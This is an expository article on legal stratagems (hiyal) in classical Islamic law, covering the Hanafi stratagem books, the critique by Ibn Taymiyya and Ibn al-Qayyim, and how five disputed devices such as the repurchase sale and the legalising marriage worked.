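# Legal stratagems (hiyal) in Islamic law and the critique by Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim

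## What a legal stratagem is, and who argued about it

A legal stratagem (Arabic *hila*, plural *hiyal*) is a lawful act, or a series of lawful acts, used to reach a result that Islamic law would otherwise block. From the late eighth century, jurists of the Hanafi school, one of the four schools of Sunni law, collected such stratagems in books. They also used a more favorable term, "way out" (*makhraj*, plural *makharij*), for a device that rescues a person from a legal difficulty. Other jurists denounced the books almost as soon as they appeared. The most thorough attack came much later, from two Hanbali scholars in Damascus, Ibn Taymiyya (1263–1328) and his student Ibn al-Qayyim (1292–1350), who argued that a stratagem with a forbidden aim is a deceit and has no legal effect.

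Suppose a man wants to trade a large heap of poor dates for a smaller heap of good ones. Islamic law forbids this trade because the quantities are unequal, so he sells the poor dates for silver coins and buys the good dates with the coins.

According to a famous hadith (a report of what Muhammad said or did), the Prophet recommended this double sale. Sadique (2008) explains in *Early Juristic Approaches to the Application of Ḥiyal* that defenders of stratagems cite it because the man wants neither sale for its own sake and makes both only to avoid a prohibition. How widely that permission applies is a separate question.

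The Arabic word *hiyal* is neutral in itself. Sadique traces it to a root that means either changing from one state to another or ability. Arabic writers also used it for ingenious machines, ruses of war and conjurors' tricks.

### The law in outline

Scholars, not states, developed the law that these jurists argued about. They derived it from the Quran and the hadith, using analogy and the consensus of earlier scholars. A scholar who answers legal questions is a mufti, his answer is a fatwa, and a judge is a qadi. Sunni jurists came to form four lasting schools, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafiʿi and Hanbali, named after the early masters Abu Hanifa (d. 767), Malik, al-Shafiʿi and Ahmad ibn Hanbal. The schools accept one another as orthodox but disagree on many points, so a judge of one school may treat a contract as binding when a judge of another would treat it as void.

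Jurists place human acts on a scale of five values: obligatory, recommended, permitted, disapproved (*makruh*) and forbidden. The Shafiʿi scholar Ibn Hajar al-ʿAsqalani (d. 1449), who wrote a commentary on the most respected collection of hadith, observed that the early Hanafi master al-Shaybani used "disapproved" to mean something close to forbidden.

Whether an act is valid, meaning that it has legal effects, is a separate question from whether it is sinful. If a sale breaks a religious rule but is still valid, the buyer owns the goods and the seller can sue for the price, though both will have to answer to God. If the sale is void, the buyer never owned the goods and has to give them back. *A New Assessment of the Jurisprudential Qualification of Legal Stratagems* (Yılmaz 2026) describes how Hanafi jurists judged a device both by its effect in court (*qada*) and by its standing in religion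 (*diyana*), and accepted that some devices take effect in court although religion forbids them. Much of the dispute about stratagems depends on this distinction, because a Shafiʿi could agree with a Hanbali that a device was wicked and still hold that it was valid.

The prohibition that comes up most often is the ban on *riba*, the forbidden gain in loans and exchanges. On a loan, *riba* means interest, so the lender may not stipulate that he gets back more than he lent. In exchanges, it covers trades that a modern reader would not think of as interest, such as swapping unequal heaps of dates, because the law requires equal quantities when someone trades gold, silver or certain staple foods for more of the same kind.

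### Which stratagems are in dispute

Definitions of *hila* differ, and this has confused the argument, because a Hanafi who praises *hiyal* and a Hanbali who condemns them may have different devices in mind. The oldest definition that Yılmaz knows of comes from the ninth-century Hanafi al-Khassaf, for whom a stratagem is something by which a man frees himself from sin and the forbidden and comes out into the lawful. On that definition, a device that leads its user into something forbidden is hardly a stratagem. Ibn Taymiyya gave a neutral definition. He wrote that in ordinary usage the word had come to mean a hidden way of getting what one wants, which takes some cleverness to notice, and that a stratagem is good or ugly depending on its aim. Rafique, Che Abdullah and Fatoni (2021), in *An Outlook of Ḥiyal (Legal Stratagems) and Its Compilations*, report that many writers, including Ibn Taymiyya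 and Ibn al-Qayyim, use the word more narrowly for a back-door way of making something forbidden permitted.

Some modern authors reserve "way out" for honest devices and "stratagem" for dishonest ones, using the user's intention as the test. This distinction is absent from the old books. The work ascribed to al-Shaybani survives in two versions, one with *makharij* ("ways out") in its title and one with only *hiyal* ("stratagems"), and Yılmaz finds that the two words mean the same thing there.

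Ibn Hajar's classification is more useful because it shows how small the disputed part is. He considered only devices that use lawful means, presumably because nobody defends the others, and sorted them by aim. In his scheme, using lawful means to secure a right or stop a wrong is recommended or even obligatory. Using them to avoid a disapproved act is recommended or at least permitted, while using them to avoid a recommended act is disapproved. Sadique points out that the jurists really differ only about using lawful means for an unlawful end, which is to defeat someone's right or bring about a wrong. Ibn Hajar himself called this forbidden. Almost everyone accepts a large number of other devices that go by the same name.

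Jurists are usually said to hold three opinions on the disputed kind, though Sadique warns that this division is too neat. The Hanafis hold the transaction valid both in court and before God, the early Malikis and Hanbalis hold it void, and al-Shafiʿi holds it valid but considers the person who makes it a sinner. However, critics could point to stratagems that Maliki and Hanbali jurists upheld, and some Hanafi jurists enforced a device in court while calling it religiously forbidden, a position very close to al-Shafiʿi's.

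### The books of stratagems

Reports ascribe a book of stratagems to each of the three founding masters of the Hanafi school: Abu Hanifa, his student Abu Yusuf (d. 798) and Muhammad ibn al-Hasan al-Shaybani (d. 805). In *Employing the Method of Ḥadīth Criticism in Verifying the Attribution of Books* (2021), Hamza al-Bakri rejected the ascriptions to Abu Hanifa and Abu Yusuf. The ascription to al-Shaybani is harder to judge. The book exists both on its own, as *al-Makharij fi al-hiyal*, and as a chapter of *al-Asl*, his compendium of Hanafi law.

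Al-Shaybani's own students disagreed about whether he wrote the book. Two of them, Abu Sulayman al-Juzjani and Abu Hafs al-Bukhari, handed down *al-Asl*. Al-Juzjani thought it unlikely that his teacher had compiled anything with the title "Book of Stratagems", which ignorant people could misuse. Abu Hafs maintained that the book was genuine. Yılmaz also quotes a report, with its chain of Hanafi transmitters, that al-Shaybani himself disowned the book, saying that it was not one of the school's books and that somebody had thrown it in among them. Ibn Abi ʿImran (d. 893), who passed the report on, named the real author as Ismaʿil ibn Hammad (d. 827), Abu Hanifa's grandson. That agrees with al-Bakri's conclusion, based on the book's own chains of transmission, that the writer was slightly younger than al-Shaybani, had studied with Abu Yusuf, and had also learned from al-Shaybani.

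The school nevertheless sided with Abu Hafs. Al-Hakim al-Shahid, a tenth-century Hanafi jurist, included the book in his abridgement of *al-Asl*, which placed it among the texts that represent the school's basic doctrine. Al-Sarakhsi (d. 1090) discussed it in the last volume of *al-Mabsut*, his commentary on the abridgement. He accepted al-Shaybani as its author and added a general defence of stratagems that later Hanafis drew on.

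Rafique and colleagues offer a further argument for al-Shaybani's authorship. Sharik ibn ʿAbdullah, the qadi of Kufa in Iraq, called the "Book of Stratagems" a book of deception, and he died in the Islamic year 177 (793 or 794), when al-Shaybani was still alive. This makes it likely that some book of stratagems was circulating by the early 790s, but it doesn't establish that al-Shaybani wrote it. Yılmaz notes that Kufan critics of that generation were attacking a book whose author nobody could name for certain.

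Yılmaz avoids the problem by examining the cases in the book rather than the book itself. Abu Bakr al-Iskaf (d. 944), a Hanafi of Balkh in Central Asia, had remarked that every case in the "Book of Stratagems" except one also appears in the rest of *al-Asl*. There al-Shaybani presents them among other rulings, as ordinary rulings by analogy, and does not call them *hila*. Yılmaz builds his argument on two notorious devices, one for escaping the alms tax and one for defeating a neighbour's right to buy, and finds the alms-tax device in *al-Asl*. This evidence does not settle who compiled the book, but it makes it hard to maintain, as some well-meaning Hanafis have, that the founders had nothing to do with its contents.

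It also bears on an older disagreement among modern historians. Joseph Schacht, the German scholar who edited the main stratagem books between 1923 and 1930, saw the devices as a compromise between the jurists' ideal law and actual custom, which let people follow custom while formally respecting the law. Cattelan (2017), in *Between Theory(-ies) and Practice(-s)*, objects that Schacht assumed a gulf between doctrine and practice, and argues that the schools' different theories of contract helped to produce different devices. Satoe Horii, in *Reconsideration of Legal Devices (Hiyal) in Islamic Jurisprudence* (2002), concludes that both Hanafi and Maliki jurists regarded stratagems as solutions drawn from jurisprudence and consistent with the spirit of the law as each school understood it. If al-Iskaf was right about *al-Asl*, Cattelan and Horii have the stronger case, at least for the early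 Hanafis, because the devices would then have grown out of the same reasoning as the rest of the doctrine.

Al-Khassaf (d. 875), who served at the caliph's court in Iraq, wrote the most famous treatise on legal stratagems. It has fifty-five chapters and mostly elaborates devices already found in the book ascribed to al-Shaybani. Al-Khassaf also collected reports of the Prophet's companions and early jurists using such devices, and several leading Hanafis, including al-Sarakhsi, wrote commentaries on his work. Sadique judges that many of his procedures stay within known legal limits, at least those of Hanafi law.

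Books of stratagems caused outrage partly because they listed every device their writers could think of, including ones that nobody was supposed to use. Some works mentioned, for instance, that a woman who wanted to end her marriage could renounce Islam. An ordinary law book would have given the same information by saying that apostasy dissolves a marriage, but in a book of stratagems it looked like advice, and opponents treated it as such. A later Hanafi manual calls this device foul and adds that the authorities should stop anyone who teaches it.

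Hanafis went on writing such works for centuries. The *Fatawa ʿAlamgiriyya*, a collection of Hanafi rulings that scholars compiled for a Mughal emperor in the seventeenth century, has twenty-nine chapters of stratagems, on subjects including worship, marriage and leases. Shafiʿi jurists also wrote books of stratagems, among them Abu Bakr al-Sayrafi and, in the eleventh century, al-Qazwini, who sorted his into forbidden, disapproved and permitted ones. His chapter of forbidden stratagems fits the Shafiʿi view that an act can be wrong and still take legal effect.

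Books against stratagems also appeared early. Al-Bukhari (d. 870) devoted part of his hadith collection, on which Ibn Hajar later commented, to reports against stratagems. He also criticised there what "some people" said, whom readers took to be Abu Hanifa or his followers. The Hanbali Ibn Batta (d. 997) wrote *Ibtal al-hiyal* ("The Invalidation of Stratagems") against a way of escaping a divorce oath, and condemned stratagems in general as fraud and hypocrisy. Later writers credit Abu Yaʿla, an eleventh-century Hanbali judge, with a book of the same title.

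### Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim

Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim, who turned these objections into a full legal argument, lived under the Mamluk sultans of Egypt and Syria. Ibn Taymiyya quarrelled with many people, including the government. Krawietz (2006), in *Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyah*, recounts that in 1318 the sultan forbade him to issue fatwas on repudiation (a husband's divorce of his wife by his own declaration) that went against the prevailing doctrine of his school. He went to prison over this and kept giving fatwas there. In 1326 the authorities arrested him again because of a treatise on visiting graves. They eventually stopped him from writing, and he died a prisoner in 1328.

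Ibn al-Qayyim got his name from his father, who was the superintendent (*qayyim*) of the Jawziyya, a law college in Damascus. He joined Ibn Taymiyya in 1313, aged twenty-one, and stayed with him to the end. When the authorities arrested Ibn Taymiyya for the last time, they paraded Ibn al-Qayyim on a camel and locked him in the same citadel, apart from his teacher, until Ibn Taymiyya died. He was milder and more bookish than his teacher, but he did not give up his teacher's opinions. In 1345 he fell out with the chief Shafiʿi judge of Damascus over shooting contests for a prize. Many jurists required a third competitor to keep the contest from being a wager, but Ibn al-Qayyim ruled that it was lawful without one. This third competitor is called a *muhallil*, "legaliser", as is the husband in the marriage that Ibn Taymiyya attacked.

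*Tahlil*, or legalising marriage, is a marriage that a woman enters with another man only so that she may lawfully return to a first husband who has divorced her three times. It is the subject of Ibn Taymiyya's main work on stratagems, *Bayan al-dalil ʿala butlan al-tahlil*, also titled *Iqamat al-dalil*. The book covers much more than *tahlil*, and Horii (2001), in *Die gesetzlichen Umgehungen im islamischen Recht (hiyal)*, a German study of evasions in Islamic law, presents it as a list of the arguments against stratagems in general.

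Ibn al-Qayyim's main discussion of stratagems is in *Iʿlam al-muwaqqiʿin*, a large work on legal theory addressed to muftis, "those who sign". Krawietz thinks it began as a guide to how muftis and their questioners should behave. In the edition Horii used, the material on stratagems takes up nearly three hundred pages of one volume, with more than a hundred examples and a long refutation of the other side's proofs. Ibn al-Qayyim returned to the subject in *Ighathat al-lahfan*, his book on the snares of the devil. It is not always possible to tell his ideas from his teacher's because, as Krawietz complains, he seldom quoted anything explicitly except the Quran and the hadith.

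Sadique sees one real difference between Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim, which is that Ibn al-Qayyim openly accepts some stratagems and gives examples, whereas Ibn Taymiyya rejects them all. But the definition that Yılmaz quotes from Ibn Taymiyya explicitly allows for good stratagems, so Ibn al-Qayyim's examples seem to develop his teacher's position more than break with it.

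## How the disputed stratagems work

Five devices recur in the dispute over stratagems. One concerns loans, one the alms tax, one the sale of land, and two divorce. On the first, the schools' positions are nearly the reverse of the common picture, in which the Hanafis accept such devices and everyone else rejects them.

### The repurchase sale

Suppose a man needs 1,000 dirhams (silver coins) now and expects to have money in a year. A merchant will advance the sum if he gets back an extra 100 dirhams. The ban on *riba* rules this out as a loan, so the merchant has to earn his profit by trade. Jurists thought of lending as a kindness. Rafique, Che Abdullah and Fatoni's *Analysis of Ḥiyal (Legal Stratagems) Cases in Islamic Financial Law* calls the loan "a gracious contract" and explains that the lender could therefore ask for his money back at any time, even if the contract named a date.

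In *ʿina*, a merchant sells a man a bale of cloth for 1,100 dirhams, due in a year, and hands it over. He then buys the bale back for 1,000 dirhams in cash. The man now has 1,000 dirhams and owes 1,100 next year, exactly as if he had taken a loan at 10%. Neither party needs to want the cloth, and the merchant can use the same bale with the next customer.

Sadique reports that Ibn al-Qayyim described people who first agree to exchange 1,000 for 1,100 and then bring out some merchandise to make the exchange lawful, although the seller never meant to part with the goods and the buyer never wanted them.

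An early report also supported opponents of the device. Imrān Ayyūb Lāhorī, a modern opponent, cites it from four hadith collections, including Ahmad ibn Hanbal's. A woman told ʿAʾisha, the Prophet's widow, that she had sold a slave to Zayd ibn Arqam for 800 dirhams on credit and then bought the same slave back from him for 600 in cash. The woman stood to gain 200 dirhams. ʿAʾisha answered that it was a very bad sale and a very bad purchase.

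Abu Hanifa and Ahmad ibn Hanbal both held this transaction impermissible. In Hanafi law, a seller who is still waiting for his price may not buy the goods back for less. This prohibition explains why anyone needed one of the devices that Rafique and colleagues collected from the books of stratagems. The device starts from the rule that buying back for less is forbidden because it amounts to a loan that yields a profit. To get round the rule, the seller sells, say, a house and a piece of cloth together for 1,100 dirhams, then buys back the house alone for 1,000. Since the two sales are not of the same thing, the 100-dirham difference can pass as the price of the cloth. Rafique and colleagues approve of most of the stratagems they study, but they describe this one as a fake arrangement.

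The Turkish legal historian Ekinci gives a different account in *Eski Hukukumuzda Hîle-i Şer'iyyeye Dair* (2006), an article on stratagems in the old law. In his example, a man sells cloth for ten dirhams at a month's credit and buys it back for five in cash. He writes that Malik forbade this, while the other jurists judged it by its appearance, as a sale. This is too broad a claim about the Hanafis. Part of the confusion probably comes from the word *ʿina*, which writers use for several ways of turning a credit purchase into cash, including some in which a third party buys the goods (the form called *tawarruq*, which Islamic banks use today). Ekinci himself mentions a "forbidden part" of the *ʿina* sale and reports that Abu Yusuf considered lending to a needy person by way of *ʿina* legally valid but religiously disapproved.

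Al-Shafiʿi allowed the simple repurchase sale. The later Shafiʿi authority al-Nawawi (d. 1277) classed it as disapproved, but a disapproved sale is still valid. If the sale is to be named after one school, it should therefore be the Shafiʿi school rather than the Hanafi.

Ibn al-Qayyim defended al-Shafiʿi. According to Sadique, he argued that al-Shafiʿi had only allowed a man to sell goods back to the person he bought them from, on the assumption that Muslims make their contracts honestly. A judge who relies on reputable witnesses has not approved of perjury if they turn out to be lying. Ibn al-Qayyim said that if al-Shafiʿi had known people were agreeing in advance to exchange 1,000 for 1,100 and calling it lawful, he would have hurried to denounce it. This generous reading of another school's founder doesn't settle whether such a contract is valid. The Shafiʿi Ibn Hajar agreed that a man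 who uses a sale to earn *riba* has committed *riba*, and that the form of a sale does not save him from the sin, but he still held that the contract stands. The schools disagree most deeply about whether a bad intention should void the contract.

The Malikis did not make the ruling depend on the parties' intention. A Maliki chapter on credit sales, published by the University of Tlemcen in Algeria, forbids any sale that leads to a forbidden result people often aim at, even when the parties have no such aim. In its example, a man sells an article for ten on credit and buys it back for five in cash. He has the article again, has paid five, and will receive ten later. The rule applies even to a merchant who innocently changes his mind about a sale. The chapter classes it as blocking the means, which is forbidding a lawful act because it leads to a forbidden one.

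Malik himself also disapproved of the reverse arrangement, in which the seller is the borrower. In his *Muwatta*, the oldest law book of his school, he objects to selling a slave-girl for 100 dinars (gold coins) on credit and buying her back for more, or on longer credit. If the seller buys her back for 120 dinars due a year after the buyer's 100, he receives 100 dinars, pays 120 a year later, and has the slave-girl back. Malik also disapproved when a buyer who regretted his purchase offered ten dinars to cancel it, because gold would be exchanged for gold on delayed terms.

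### The legalising marriage

In classical Islamic law, a husband may take his wife back after a first or second divorce, but not after a third. Quran 2:230 then forbids him to remarry her until she has married another man. If that man divorces her, the verse allows her and her first husband to return to each other, provided they think they can keep within God's limits.

The rule gives a husband a reason not to pronounce a third divorce, since he may lose his wife to another man, perhaps for good. Many husbands pronounced it anyway, and they did not have to divorce on three separate occasions to reach the limit. Ekinci notes that Hanafi law treats three divorces in a single utterance as valid, although the act is disapproved to the point of being forbidden. A husband could therefore end his marriage with one angry sentence, even if neither spouse wanted it to end.

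Such a couple could use *tahlil* to remarry. The woman completes the waiting period required of a divorced woman before she can remarry. Another man marries her, sleeps with her and divorces her. After a further waiting period, she marries her first husband again. Each event that the verse mentions has then taken place. The first husband may even pay the dower, the sum a bridegroom owes his bride. In an Arabic article on stratagems in family law, Nurul Badriyah binti Ali (2016) quotes a description in which he tells the other man to marry her and promises to provide it.

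Hardly anyone defended this as decent behaviour. In one hadith the Prophet curses both the legaliser and the man for whom he legalises, and another hadith calls the legaliser a borrowed billy goat. *Siyar Hathth* (2007), the modern edition of a treatise on triple divorce, traces the curse through several of the Prophet's companions, including Ibn Masʿud, ʿAli and Abu Hurayra, and through the collections of Ahmad, Abu Dawud, al-Tirmidhi, al-Nasaʾi and Ibn Majah. Al-Tirmidhi asked al-Bukhari about Abu Hurayra's version, and al-Bukhari called it good. Al-Tirmidhi also recorded that the caliphs ʿUmar and ʿUthman, and ʿUmar's son ʿAbdallah, followed the hadith.

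The schools disagreed about whether the marriage is valid, since a curse does not settle that question. Ekinci reports that the Malikis and Hanbalis reject the marriage both when the parties stipulate that the new husband will divorce the woman and when he merely intends to. If the second marriage is void, she has not yet married another husband as the verse requires, so she remains forbidden to the first. If he takes her back anyway, they are living together unlawfully, perhaps without knowing it.

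The Shafiʿis judge the marriage by what the contract contains. Nurul Badriyah binti Ali cites the modern jurist Wahba al-Zuhayli for the Shafiʿi ruling that the marriage is valid but disapproved when the man's aim stays in his mind. The contract has all its parts and meets its outward conditions, and a private motive does not invalidate it. Ibn Hajar still counted such a man as a legaliser who falls under the curse. The ruling does not cover a contract that expressly requires the husband to divorce his wife, and a Shafiʿi has no reason to overlook such a term, because it is no longer private.

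Al-Bukhari disliked the reasoning by which a Hanafi could uphold a marriage despite an improper term, and he recorded it for that reason. In *Tricks*, the part of his collection on stratagems, he discusses *shighar*, an arrangement in which two men give each other their daughters or sisters in marriage and neither pays a dower. The Prophet forbade it, but al-Bukhari writes that "some people" say the marriage is valid and the condition void. The judge strikes out the improper term and keeps the rest. If he treats a legalising marriage in the same way, he strikes out the promise to divorce, and an ordinary marriage remains. The new husband may then keep the woman or divorce her, and if he divorces her, her first husband may marry her.

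But al-Bukhari also reports that the same people held temporary marriage (*mutʿa*) void, while others would have struck out the time limit and upheld the marriage too. A man who marries a woman intending to divorce her the next morning comes very close to marrying her for a fixed time. A Hanafi who made that comparison could reject *tahlil* without departing from his school's principles.

Al-Shatibi, a fourteenth-century Maliki from Granada, opposed stratagems, but even he classed the legalising marriage as doubtful rather than plainly forbidden. He recognised that it outwardly meets the verse's requirement. He rejected it because the second husband supplies only the form of a marriage, which serves none of the purposes of marriage and has no prospect of lasting.

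### Giving property away before the alms tax falls due

Zakat, the alms tax, is one of the basic duties of a Muslim, and the poor have a claim to it. An owner owes it only if he has held at least a minimum amount, called the *nisab*, for a full year. The rate on money is 2.5% a year, so a man who has kept 1,000 dirhams for a year owes 25.

A man with 1,000 dirhams can avoid zakat by never owning the money for a full year. On the last day of the year, he gives it to somebody he trusts. When the year ends, he owes nothing because he no longer owns the money, and the recipient owes nothing because he has owned it for only a day. The giver then takes back his gift and can repeat this every year. Over ten years he saves 250 dirhams, but he risks the recipient keeping the money.

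Al-Bukhari collected several versions of this, and in each one "some people" say that the man owes nothing. One man has 120 camels, on which he would owe two young she-camels, and slaughters them or gives them away to avoid the tax. Another has twenty camels, on which he would owe four sheep, and sells them or gives them away before the year is out. A third exchanges his camels for other camels, or for sheep, cattle or silver, one day before the tax is due. Hadith Unlocked's *Tricks* has a further case, in which a man gives away 1,000 dirhams or more, leaves the money with the recipient for years as part of a scheme, and then takes it back. "Some people" say that neither of them owes zakat. Al-Bukhari complains that whoever says this has gone against the Prophet on gifts and has cancelled the zakat as well. He means that the Prophet condemned taking back a gift, so the device depends on a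 second wrong.

Al-Bukhari also tried to show that his opponents contradicted themselves. They said that a man who sells his camels a day before zakat falls due owes nothing on them, but also that he may validly pay his zakat a day or even a year early. Al-Bukhari leaves the reader to conclude that if an early payment counts as zakat, the duty must already exist in some form, and a last-minute sale should not cancel it. The objection is fair but not decisive, because a Hanafi could reply that a person may pay a debt before it falls due, and that accepting an early payment doesn't mean anyone could have demanded it.

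Al-Bukhari had a better text in the instructions on zakat that Abu Bakr, the first caliph, wrote out from the Prophet's rules. They forbid people to combine separate property or divide combined property to avoid the tax. For example, two men with forty sheep each owe one sheep apiece, but if they combine their flocks, they owe only one sheep between them. Mixing flocks is lawful in itself, but the instructions forbid it when the owners do it to pay less. The year-end gift is a stratagem for the same reason, since the giver uses a lawful act to avoid zakat.

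Writers often connect the zakat device with Abu Yusuf, who became chief judge of the caliphate. In a well-known story, he gave his property to his wife near the end of each year and she later gave it back, so that neither of them ever owed zakat. Ekinci argues that most of the stratagems attributed to Abu Yusuf have no foundation and appear in the books of other schools, whose jurists had reasons to think badly of him.

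Ekinci's best evidence is Abu Yusuf's own book on taxation, *Kitab al-Kharaj*, where he writes that it is not permissible to transfer property to someone else as the year runs out so that both people's holdings fall below the zakat minimum, and that believers should avoid such devices. Sadique records that Abu Yusuf retracted his approval of some stratagems for evading zakat. This would explain both traditions, since he could have defended the device when he was younger and condemned it later.

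They can also be reconciled without assuming a change of mind. When "some people" say that nothing is due, they may mean only that a tax collector can demand nothing. Abu Yusuf could have agreed with that and still have thought that the man had done something no Muslim should do. The Malikis and Hanbalis went further and gave the transfer no effect, so the owner still owes his 25 dirhams.

Hanafis did not accept every trick of this type, and Ekinci describes one that he considers plainly void. A rich man hides a gold object in a sack of wheat and gives the sack to a poor man as his zakat. He then asks the poor man what he could do with so much wheat, and buys the sack back. The rich man believes he has discharged a debt equal to the value of the gold, but Ekinci says he has paid only the wheat or its price, because the poor man did not know about the gold.

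### Defeating a neighbour's right to buy

When someone sells a share in land or a house, pre-emption lets a co-owner take the buyer's place by paying the sale price. Hanafi law also gives this right to a neighbour. The right protects people from having a stranger forced on them where they may share a wall, a path or a water channel.

Al-Bukhari illustrates the spirit of the right with a story about Abu Rafiʿ, a companion of the Prophet, who wanted another companion, Saʿd, to buy his house. In Markaz Al-Huda's version of *Sahih al-Bukhari*, Saʿd refused to pay more than four hundred, in instalments, although Abu Rafiʿ had already turned down five hundred in cash. Abu Rafiʿ told Saʿd that he was selling to him at the lower price only because he had heard the Prophet say that a neighbour has the better claim to his neighbour's care.

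Directly after this tradition, al-Bukhari describes ways of defeating the neighbour's right. The most ingenious is in *Sahih al-Bukhari 6980*. Buyer and seller agree on a stated price of 20,000 dirhams for a house. The buyer pays 9,999 dirhams in silver, and the seller accepts a single gold dinar in settlement of the remaining 10,001. A dinar was worth perhaps ten or twenty dirhams, so the buyer has paid a little over 10,000. But a neighbour who wants to exercise his right must match the stated price of 20,000, so he has to pay almost twice as much as the buyer or give up.

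The seller takes a gold dinar because the *riba* rule of equal quantities does not apply between silver and gold, which people may exchange at any ratio as long as they settle on the spot. If he took one silver dirham for a debt of 10,001, it would look like a discount, and the neighbour could ask for the same discount. Taking a dinar is a separate currency exchange in which the neighbour has no share, so the price of the house remains 20,000.

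The fictitious price leads to odd results if the purchase goes wrong. According to the translation on Alim, a site for hadith texts, if the house turns out to belong to somebody else, the sale falls through and the buyer recovers what he paid, 9,999 dirhams and a dinar. If he instead returns the house because of a defect, he recovers 20,000 dirhams, nearly 10,000 more than he paid. The Hanafis who taught this were consistent, since they had said that the price was 20,000 and a buyer who returns defective goods gets the price back. Al-Bukhari took the result as proof that they had licensed cheating among Muslims, and he quoted the Prophet's rule that a Muslim must not sell another Muslim anything diseased, bad or stolen. A judge who went by the money actually paid would have let the neighbour have the house for 9,999 dirhams and a dinar, and would have refunded the same amount to a buyer who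 found a defect.

Simpler methods were also used to avoid a neighbour's right of pre-emption. In one, translated in Parallel Quran's *Sahih al-Bukhari*, the buyer first buys one share in a hundred and then the other ninety-nine. The neighbour can claim only the first share, because by the second sale the buyer is a co-owner, whose claim ranks ahead of a neighbour's. In another, the owner gives the house away, marks out its boundaries and hands it over, and the recipient gives him 1,000 dirhams in return. Pre-emption applies to sales, and this transfer is formally a gift.

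Al-Bukhari remarked that his opponent gives the neighbour the right of pre-emption and then destroys it. This is a good point against the Hanafis in particular, because jurists who grant pre-emption only to co-owners do not need a device against neighbours. Some Hanafis may have found the neighbour's right too wide and wanted to leave owners a way out of it. But this would be an awkward way to narrow the rule, since the right would then hold only against sellers who had not had legal advice on how to avoid it.

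Abu Hanifa's two leading pupils disagreed, but both accepted that a person should not use a stratagem to destroy a right that already exists. Sadique takes the details from al-Kasani, a twelfth-century Hanafi. Suppose a house has been sold and the neighbour is entitled to it. If the buyer offers him money to give up his claim and he agrees, under Hanafi law he loses the house and cannot collect the money. Jurists disapproved of luring him into this.

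Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani disagreed about earlier devices that prevent the right from arising, such as the inflated price or the pretended gift. Al-Shaybani considered these disapproved as well, because preventing a right amounts to annulling it. Abu Yusuf allowed them, arguing that an owner may lawfully sell or give away his house on whatever terms he likes and that nobody can violate a right that does not yet exist. Al-Kasani called al-Shaybani's view the cautious one but reported that the school's ruling follows Abu Yusuf. Abu Yusuf's reasoning also covers a man who gives away his dirhams on the last day of the zakat year, yet he changed his position on zakat. He seems to have been more willing to permit devices that disadvantage neighbours than those that disadvantage the poor.

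### Divorce for compensation, to escape an oath

A husband could also make a triple divorce conditional on a future event. During a quarrel with his brother, he might swear that his wife is divorced three times if he ever speaks to the man again. On the prevailing view, the divorce took effect as soon as he spoke to his brother, and his wife could not return to him without first marrying someone else. Enforcing such oaths teaches people to be careful, but it also punishes a wife who may have had nothing to do with the quarrel.

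The device uses *khulʿ*, a divorce that a wife obtains by paying her husband compensation, often by giving up her dower. The couple end their marriage by *khulʿ*, and he speaks to his brother while they are unmarried. This meets the condition of the oath, but the triple divorce has no effect because he has no wife. The two then marry again under a new contract, and he can speak to his brother freely. At worst he has used up one of his three divorces. Unlike *tahlil*, which allows a couple to remarry after a triple divorce, this device prevents the triple divorce, so the woman does not have to consummate a marriage with another man.

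The stratagem works only if the oath belonged to the marriage that existed when he swore it and was used up while the two were apart. But Ahmad ibn Hanbal, Sadique reports, ruled that the oath applies again as soon as the couple remarry, and Ibn Batta later upheld this ruling. On that view the procedure gains the husband nothing, because his wife is triply divorced the next time he speaks to his brother.

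Ibn Batta also objected to the *khulʿ* itself. He collected reports from the Prophet's companions and other early authorities that only the wife can initiate this form of divorce, and only when the couple have become incompatible. It exists to free a woman from a marriage she cannot bear. In Ibn Batta's view, a husband therefore has no right to propose it to a contented wife so that he can marry her again the next week. If the early reports are sound, this argument is stronger than Ahmad's because it rules out the first step of the device. It is also harder for a judge to apply, because he must find out who first suggested the divorce and whether the couple were really unhappy, whereas Ahmad's rule requires him to know only that the man swore, remarried and spoke to his brother.

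This device has the most sympathetic users of the five. They want to stay married, take no money from anyone, and evade only the consequence of a rash oath. Ibn Taymiyya later took a different approach to such couples from Ibn Batta's, questioning whether this kind of oath should cause a divorce at all.

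## The Hanafi defence

In a report that Ibn Batta preserved in *Ibtal al-hiyal*, Ahmad ibn Hanbal said that Abu Hanifa and his companions took the Prophet's precedents and contrived to undo them, and that when they heard something was forbidden, they schemed until they had made it lawful. When a student asked whether a man could use a stratagem to get out of an oath, Ahmad said no.

Al-Sarakhsi gave the classic reply in *al-Mabsut*, arguing that ordinary law is full of stratagems. For example, if a man in love asks for a stratagem to reach the woman he wants, the answer is to marry her. If he desires a slave-girl, he can buy her. If he is tired of his wife, he can divorce her, and if he regrets it, he can take her back. Al-Sarakhsi concluded that anyone who dislikes stratagems in legal matters really dislikes the rules of the law, and he attributed this to a lack of thought.

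The Hanafi argument has force because every contract changes someone's legal position, and people make contracts because they want that change. A woman, for example, is forbidden to a man until they make a marriage contract, which makes her lawful to him. If it were wrong in itself to use a lawful act to reach something otherwise forbidden, marriage would be wrong. So a critic has to explain what is wrong with the disputed devices beyond their being clever and effective.

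But most of al-Sarakhsi's examples are easy. A man who marries wants a wife, and a man who buys a slave wants to own her, whereas a merchant who sells cloth and immediately buys it back has no interest in the cloth. His last example, a couple who want to reunite after a third divorce, is harder. He says the device is for the woman to marry another man who sleeps with her. He lists this with the others without asking whether the second husband intends to stay married, which is the question at issue in the dispute over legalising marriage.

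### Al-Sarakhsi's criterion

Al-Sarakhsi approved of only some stratagems. He wrote that a stratagem is good if a man uses it to escape what is forbidden or to reach what is lawful. It is disapproved if he uses it to destroy another person's right, to disguise a wrong, or to cast doubt on a right. He supported this with Quran 5:2, which tells believers to help one another in piety and not in sin and aggression. Sadique cites a report from Abu Hafs in which al-Shaybani, who lived earlier, states the same criterion in nearly the same words.

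Many of the devices in al-Sarakhsi's *al-Mabsut* pass this test easily. Suppose a tenant takes a house for several years but mainly needs it in the last one, and fears that the lease will end early because the landlord may die or fall heavily into debt. *Al-Mabsut* advises him to agree on a low rent for the early years and a high rent for the last. He then loses little if the lease ends early, and the landlord has a reason not to look for an excuse to end it. A landlord who fears that his tenant will leave should put most of the rent in the first year. Al-Sarakhsi adds that two separate contracts are safer, because some judges, following the early jurist Ibn Abi Layla, would spread the total rent evenly over the whole term.

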